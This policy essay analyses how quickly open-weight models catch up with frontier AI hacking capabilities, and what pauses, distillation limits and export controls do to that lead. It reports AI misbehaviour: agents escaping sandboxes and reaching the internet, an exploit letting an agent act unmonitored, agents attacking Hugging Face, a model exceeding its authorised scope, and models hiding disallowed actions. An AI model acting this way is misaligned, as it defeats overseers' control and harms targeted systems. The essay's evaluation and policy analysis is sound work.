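Models that run at home are further behind. Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on a general index of ability in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. These data end in August 2025. The lag in ordinary use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

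### Whether the gap is narrowing

AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months for open models is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for those released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's figures rose slightly, from an average lag of three months and 7 index points between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months and 8 points in its later analysis. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

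These results are compatible if open models have been catching up faster at hacking than at other things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, found evidence of this when it tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The pattern is recent, since CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 found only a modest improvement over an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking.

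A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability, because the frontier has also sped up. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If the length doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can. The leader's tasks are then 1.7 to 2.4 times as long with the 2025 figures, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long with the 2026 figures. On this rough calculation, defenders have lost preparation time even though open models are no closer to the frontier in ability.

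All these estimates also measure past lags, by comparing an existing open model with the closed models it matches. Nobody can yet measure how long the newest closed model will stay ahead, and a sudden jump in capability may take longer to copy. AISI warned that its result didn't predict when open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had observed.

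### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights came out. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited the tests the institutes could run.

The first test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and records how far the model gets with each one, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to executing any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, and the leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models reached the last and most serious stage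 for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It took over the whole network in one run out of ten, whereas the best closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

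In April, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same network and Mythos Preview 22, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By average progress, Kimi K3 had caught up with Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, five months earlier. But Kimi K3 also completed the full attack, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in three runs out of ten.

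For misuse, an occasional success may matter more than average performance, because an attacker can try again. At GLM-5.2's price, ten runs would cost $460. But a failed attempt against a real company may set off an alarm, and the simulated network has no alarms or defenders. One success in ten runs is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate of less than 1 per cent or more than 40 per cent.

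### Whether open models have matched the frontier of April 2026

If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at hacking between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months.

The main candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 beat even newer American models on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well on other security tests.

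By late September, Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models were strong at building complete exploits on their own. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The newspaper also reports CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

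Other evaluators estimate a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests. The security company Irregular, which ran long, multi-stage attacks, first saw comparable progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Lags in the table are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch.

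| Evaluator | Result for GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (The Straits Times) | Working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos | About April 2026 |
| CAISI (The Straits Times) | About four months behind | About April 2026 |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | Six to seven months behind | January or February 2026 |
| Irregular (Pogorelec) | 3 of 13 long attack scenarios completed at least once | December 2025 |

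The disagreement looks much like the one over earlier models. GLM-5.3 does best at exploiting a single flaw and worst at carrying out a long attack. Anthropic's comparison is the most direct, but the company competes with Z.ai, and finding GLM-5.3 dangerous strengthens its argument that Z.ai released the model without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic also had to concede that its own restricted model had lost most of its lead in five months.

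Memorisation may also inflate GLM-5.3's scores in some tests. Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code, although its instructions forbade this, and that such code helped in about 80 per cent of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. Recalling the published fix for an old flaw doesn't show that a model can find a new one. But GLM-5.3 can do more than recall code, as researchers at Epoch AI used it to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. Lambert (2026) cites this work in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and thinks GLM-5.3 has crossed the capability threshold that Mythos Preview set, although he also thinks many people exaggerated how much harm would follow.

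A DeepSeek open-weight model may also have caught up with the April models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported in November that the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. The DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives, against 81 per cent for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to use one company's network to get into another's. There DeepSeek achieved 21 of the 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Vals did not report a comparison with either April model, but GPT-6 Sol Daybreak is newer than both, so a model this close to it could well match them.

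An open-weight model had therefore probably come close to Mythos Preview at building single exploits within five months. It had probably matched GPT-5.5 as well, since GPT-5.5 scored 41 on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57, according to figures that Mediafax reproduces. It has not been shown to have caught up on long attacks, and Irregular's result is evidence that it had not. The best test would be The Last Ones, where a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, but none of the evaluations in the table used that test.

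By then frontier models had advanced again. In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which has security software and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and cost $168. A setup mistake made the attack easier than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the usual lag applies, an open-weight model that can do the same will appear between January and April 2027.

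### How capabilities spread

A follower can gain a capability in five ways: by training a model independently, downloading published weights, distilling a stronger model, stealing weights, or learning the leader's methods from its staff and publications.

Pilz and colleagues model how capabilities spread through independent training. The speed of this process depends on how much computing power the follower can get, which is in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. If he is right, Moonshot's resources were closer to the leaders' than outsiders assumed, which makes its short lag less surprising.

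Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to everyone at once, so a criminal's own budget hardly matters. He only has to wait for the fastest developer willing to publish to catch up with the frontier, plus any delay before it releases the weights, which was two weeks for GLM-5.3. Publication also lets users avoid restrictions that the developer places on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. But publication doesn't explain how Z.ai came to have such a model only months after Anthropic.

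In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. This replaces some of the most expensive parts of development, such as paying experts to write examples or letting a model find good solutions by trial and error. The stronger model's developer can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts or refusing certain requests, but it can't sell a useful service without giving out answers that others could train on.

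Anyone who steals a frontier model gets all its abilities without a lag. The published lags don't account for a state that steals a model and keeps it secret, because no benchmark would record it. Theft isn't needed to explain the known open-weight models. Kimi K3's results are even evidence against it, because a copy of a leading US model would also have matched that model at exploiting flaws.

Ideas spread when employees change jobs, when researchers publish papers, and when a product proves that something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, without publishing the method. DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks just over four months later. DeepSeek had to work out its own method, but it knew the effort would probably succeed.

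### Why the lag is shorter than training costs predict

Epoch AI's data include an example of a lag much shorter than training requirements would imply. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. In May, a new version of DeepSeek's R1 got practically the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. At Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year, an eightfold reduction in compute should take 11 months. Cheaper chips don't affect this comparison, because it counts operations. For DeepSeek to achieve the reduction in three months through general progress alone, algorithms would have to improve about 4,000-fold a year.

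Some of this gap isn't real. Anthropic may not have used its compute as efficiently as possible, and DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the tests. OpenAI's o1 had also reached a similar score in December 2024, which makes the lag just over five months, though that is still less than half of eleven months. Distillation and the spread of ideas are the obvious candidates to explain the rest, because both let a follower skip work that the leader had to do. Using the highest estimates of algorithmic progress doesn't change this conclusion, because those estimates measure catch-up and so already include whatever followers gained from distillation and shared ideas.

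The evidence that particular companies relied on distillation is mostly circumstantial. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. It released GLM-5.2 less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, so GPT-5.5 could have contributed only to the last stages of training. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3.

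The Decoder sees support for Kratsios in Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would collect many good examples of programming and general knowledge but few of exploitation. Its model would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. This is a reasonable guess, but a company that had copied nobody and hadn't trained its model to attack software would get the same results.

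Z.ai's models fit the theory less well. If GLM-5.2 had learned mainly from filtered American models, hacking should have been its weak point, yet CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.1, outperformed Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the testers had discovered themselves and never made public. One of these flaws allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai could not have tuned its model to that test, and imitating Opus 4.6 alone would be unlikely to produce a model that beats it. The result doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can start from another model's answers and then improve on them with its own training.

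GLM-5.3 is further evidence that distillation doesn't fully explain how other models catch up. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months, even though Z.ai had little opportunity to collect Mythos Preview's answers because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. Developers can also train a model to build exploits independently, by trial and error, because a computer can automatically check whether an attack worked. Z.ai may have needed little from Anthropic beyond the knowledge that a language model could do this.

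## What frontier rules do to a capability lead

When GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview within five months, it narrowed Anthropic's lead over a competitor, the United States' lead over China, and software defenders' lead over attackers. Advocates of frontier governance tend to treat these as a single lead, but a policy can lengthen one while shortening another.

### Three kinds of lead

A careful developer that is ahead of careless ones can spend time on testing without falling behind. A government can protect this lead by requiring the same safety tests of every developer in the country, because a careless company then gains nothing by skipping them. But the tests take time, and foreign developers don't have to run them, so the country's lead over them may shrink.

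A state's lead over its rivals matters most to governments that expect AI to bring military or economic power. If the US government waived safety tests to stay ahead of China, American developers as a group would move faster, but a company that kept testing voluntarily would fall behind one that stopped.

Defenders have a lead over attackers when they get a capability first. Anthropic gave defenders this lead by restricting Mythos to selected organisations, but doing so reduced its own lead over other developers. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

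The idea of a national lead is also vague. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead refers to, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. He doubts that a slightly better model brings military domination, since manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances matter too. Lag figures measure how long China takes to match an American test score, but they don't measure what the United States can do in the meantime.

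### Ways to protect a lead

Anyone who steals a leading developer's model weights catches up immediately, so every other way of protecting a lead depends on keeping the weights safe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat patching known flaws in a company's computers as manageable, but expect more trouble from disloyal employees and from the conflict between tight security and fast research.

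Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, is replacing outside software components with its own, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The fixes are evidence of effort, but their number doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

OpenAI's tests of its own defences show how hard the problem is. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments they run in. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

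The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found an exploit that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. All these tests concerned agents escaping rather than theft, though a thief could use some of the same flaws.

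A developer can also keep the weights to itself and offer a new model to selected customers first. This staged access keeps the model away from most criminals and gives followers fewer of its answers to train on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a case in which learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months. If American developers then hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

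Staged access protects a capability lead for only a limited time, since Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits despite the restriction. Z.ai might have caught up sooner without the restriction, but nobody can observe that.

Limits on distillation are a more direct way to stop followers from learning from the leader's answers. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely.

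Even a perfect ban on distillation would not add the whole difference of about seven months to the lead. ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting", because Chinese developers benefit from following the leaders in several ways at once. They also use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and train on the same specialised datasets more cheaply. A limit on distillation leaves these routes open, along with theft and published research.

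Export controls instead reduce the number of advanced chips that followers can buy. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. With algorithms improving tenfold a year, the lag formula given earlier puts a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute a little over a year behind. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that could not follow. The match may be a coincidence, since national totals don't show how much compute one developer puts into one training run.

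By the same formula, each time tighter controls halve a follower's compute, its lag grows by three to four months, provided it trains its models independently. The lag grows less if the follower can copy from the leader.

Chips are also smuggled past export controls, and Barnett notes that they may leave no formal record for investigators to trace. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of having chips that the controls cover. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose tracking shipments and inventories, and fitting chips with geolocation. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three export control bills in Congress, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

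### What a pause costs

Rules that apply only at the frontier slow only frontier developers. Mandatory tests, compute limits and full pauses all reduce the lead, and how much depends on whether followers can advance without the leader. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed, so the follower has today what the leader had four months ago. The leader then stops all progress for P months and afterwards resumes at its old speed. An independent follower keeps advancing throughout. A wholly dependent follower only reproduces what the leader had four months earlier, and a half-dependent one makes half of its progress in each way. If d is the dependent share of the follower's progress, the lead that remains four months after the pause is

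lead = 4 − (1 − d) × P

Each table cell gives the lead, in months, when the pause ends and then four months later. A minus sign means the follower is ahead.

| Length of pause | Independent follower (d = 0) | Half-dependent follower (d = ½) | Wholly dependent follower (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5, then 3.5 | 3.5, then 3.75 | 3.5, then 4 |
| Three months | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2.5 | 1, then 4 |
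| One year | −8, then −8 | −4, then −2 | 0, then 4 |

A follower's dependence on the leader matters only after the first four months of a pause, because until then the follower is still working through what the leader has already done. A wholly dependent follower catches up and then stops. When the leader starts again, that follower has nothing new to copy for four months, so the full lead returns, whereas an independent follower keeps everything it gained.

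A two-week pause therefore reduces the lead only slightly, whatever one believes about followers. In all three cases, a three-month pause leaves only one month of lead when it ends, which would be the most dangerous moment if the lead was meant to protect defenders. The effect of a one-year pause depends almost entirely on d.

The independent case fits the leading American companies best, since they have comparable resources. If one of them pauses alone for three months, it can expect to permanently lose most of a four-month lead over the others.

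Chinese developers are unlikely to be that independent, because they have far less compute. On the figures above, without help they would need about a year to match the last American model from before the pause. They could get there sooner by copying, but would then need better chips and algorithms to go further. If every American developer paused for a year, Chinese developers might roughly catch up.

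ChinaTalk is more optimistic about milder measures. It expects limits on inputs such as compute to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. By the formula, giving up half its compute would set a developer back only three to four months.

Holding back a finished model differs from pausing because the leader's research continues. If the leader delays each release by six months and the follower is half-dependent, the follower loses three months of progress, and the leader's private lead grows from four months to seven. But because of the six-month delay, the best model available to the public is only one month ahead of the follower's. Defenders benefit from the larger lead only if the developer gives them access before the public release.

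### The pauses of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors, the news site Semafor reported. There is a case for this condition, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but every company can say the same of its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will rarely have the lead it requires before pausing.

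Accidents led to the first pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI then paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for another 11 days. Pauses of that length fall in the first row of the table, where most of the lead remains in every case.

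OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had released version 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so customers waited about two months at most.

Anthropic's pause was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the protection of its weights and its models' alignment, or how well they behave as people intend. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News. Smaller experiments continued, which will make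 up for some of the delay.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading in November. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

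Six weeks is also short relative to Anthropic's pace. METR found that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a company could stop for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. Amodei had spent almost two months publicly asking the industry to slow down when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding.

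### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei (2026) made that request in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

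A year or two is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as Anthropic's delay, and no company could give up that much time alone. Amodei therefore proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to their speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He argued that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead. The commercial claim is convincing, because if American companies slow down equally, their order stays the same. Keeping the national lead depends on chip controls, on China's dependence on American models, or on an agreement with China.

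In November he added proposals for federal law, including one to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Another would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule for itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September that the industry needed to pace the frontier. After Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. OpenAI also suggested tracking the pace by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. This would give regulators one number to follow, but it would miss abilities models gain in later training.

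President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. His former AI adviser David Sacks had similarly argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

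Sacks is right that a lead of six to nine months would not survive a long pause if China were fully independent. But he counts only the months that American developers would lose by pausing. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers gain about the same number of months by following American ones, so reducing that help could offset some of the delay. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back a model without a law, though it doesn't show that a less careful company would.

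Trump's position has also softened in one respect. At the end of September, he and several companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It did not commit anyone to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Thezvi adds that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

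China's state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The plan does seek both a wider American lead and China's cooperation. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States obtain a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade.

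*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, examines the same tension using a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the follower races to overtake it.

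Amodei fears the sprint and would prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and a smaller supply of chips does not have that effect. The column concludes that he should have written less about chips and more about sharing information about accidents with Beijing. The result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but it points to a limit of export controls, which cannot make the other side want to slow down.

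Any agreement would also need verification. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one running a model for customers. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to admit the other's evaluators.

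### Whether seeking a lead is itself a hazard

Amodei defends seeking a lead as a way to improve the whole industry. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and believes it works better when the company is ahead. A company with a lead of several months can also hold back a model without falling behind, and Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is the clearest example.

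But Amodei concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Thezvi thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's progress encourages others to race while its safety standards remain, in his view, far too low. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

Events in 2026 support both of them to some extent. Anthropic gave up months with Mythos and weeks with its next model, so a lead did allow some caution. But its rate of progress doubled in the same year, which leaves everyone who has to prepare with less time.

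A lead may also give a few companies too much power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that unregulated competition is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning it. He objects to letting the leading companies set their own pace. Limits agreed among competitors would need an antitrust exemption and could protect the leading companies from those behind them. Amodei answers that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, so he wants legislation. Legislation would meet part of Karpf's objection, but the companies would still have a strong interest in how it was written.

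The hazard is more serious between states. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country close to dominance in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled its system or lost control of it. They say this would give the rivals a reason to sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. They think the threat of sabotage could deter every country from seeking dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. Relying on this is risky because a government would have to judge from the outside how close its rival was to dominance.

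They see more room for cooperation in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, since every government has an interest in that. When China secures a model's weights or stops chips from reaching a criminal group, the United States becomes safer too. Although the two countries compete for the lead, both gain when defenders stay ahead of attackers. In September, at the height of the argument over pacing, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other.

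## Early warning from frontier models

Supporters of frontier governance hope to learn of a dangerous capability while it still exists only in a few closely watched models. That warning would come earlier than any from the hotline between Washington and Beijing, which would be used to report AI accidents after they happen.

### What a warning needs

Five things have to go right:

1. The capability appears first in a model that someone supervises.
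2. Someone tests for it.
3. The test reveals it.
4. The result reaches people who can act on it.
5. Those people still have time to act.

A single failure can ruin the warning, so the whole chain is less reliable than any of its steps. If each of the five steps worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). At 80 per cent each, the figure would be 33 per cent. These rates are invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. A company that skimps on testing will probably also report late, so warnings are most likely to fail at careless companies, where they matter most.

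Pilz and colleagues argue that society's chance to prepare depends on the time between a developer's *disclosure* of a capability and its spread to malicious actors. Any delay before disclosure therefore uses up part of the lag:

time to act = lag − time to discover − time to disclose

AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months. If a developer takes two months to notice a capability and another month to report it, defenders have one to four months left. Pilz and colleagues add that some capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available. Attackers may then learn of them as soon as defenders do.

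### Dangers that nobody has listed

An evaluation tests for a danger that somebody has already imagined. AISI's testers know that criminals take over company networks, so they built an imitation network and measured how far models could get. A test like this can show that a known danger has arrived or grown, but it reveals little about a danger nobody thought to test for.

People also discover unforeseen dangers by using a new model for daily work, scanning records of what it did, or investigating an accident. Anthropic used both staff reports and automated monitoring for Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests. The company reports rare cases in which its models took clearly disallowed actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

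Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was a partial surprise. Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. But AISI had been testing models' hacking ability since 2023, so suitable tests already existed. A similar side effect in a field without tests might have gone unnoticed until customers found it.

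### The warning from Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. It had never done this for an earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, according to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

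The company's testers were most concerned that the model could turn such flaws into working components of an attack, then combine those components into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A test that only counted flaws would have missed this ability.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. This decision was the most important response to the warning, and it was voluntary, since Anthropic states in the System Card that its own safety policy did not require it.

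GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, appeared in August, between five and six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The announcement of Mythos Preview came six weeks into that period, which left defenders about three-quarters of it. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

AISI also tested the model and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to take over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

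But Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. In May, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, as Kumail Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

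The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The change on Cooling Tower matters more, because it shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated, in this case about a month after the failure in April.

Neither version faced defenders or alarms, so many real targets would be harder. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so more computing power would probably have produced better results.

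### Who received the warning

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave restricted access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, while about 200 had access to the model.

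In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and the next adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. The highest is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic vets these organisations with the US government.

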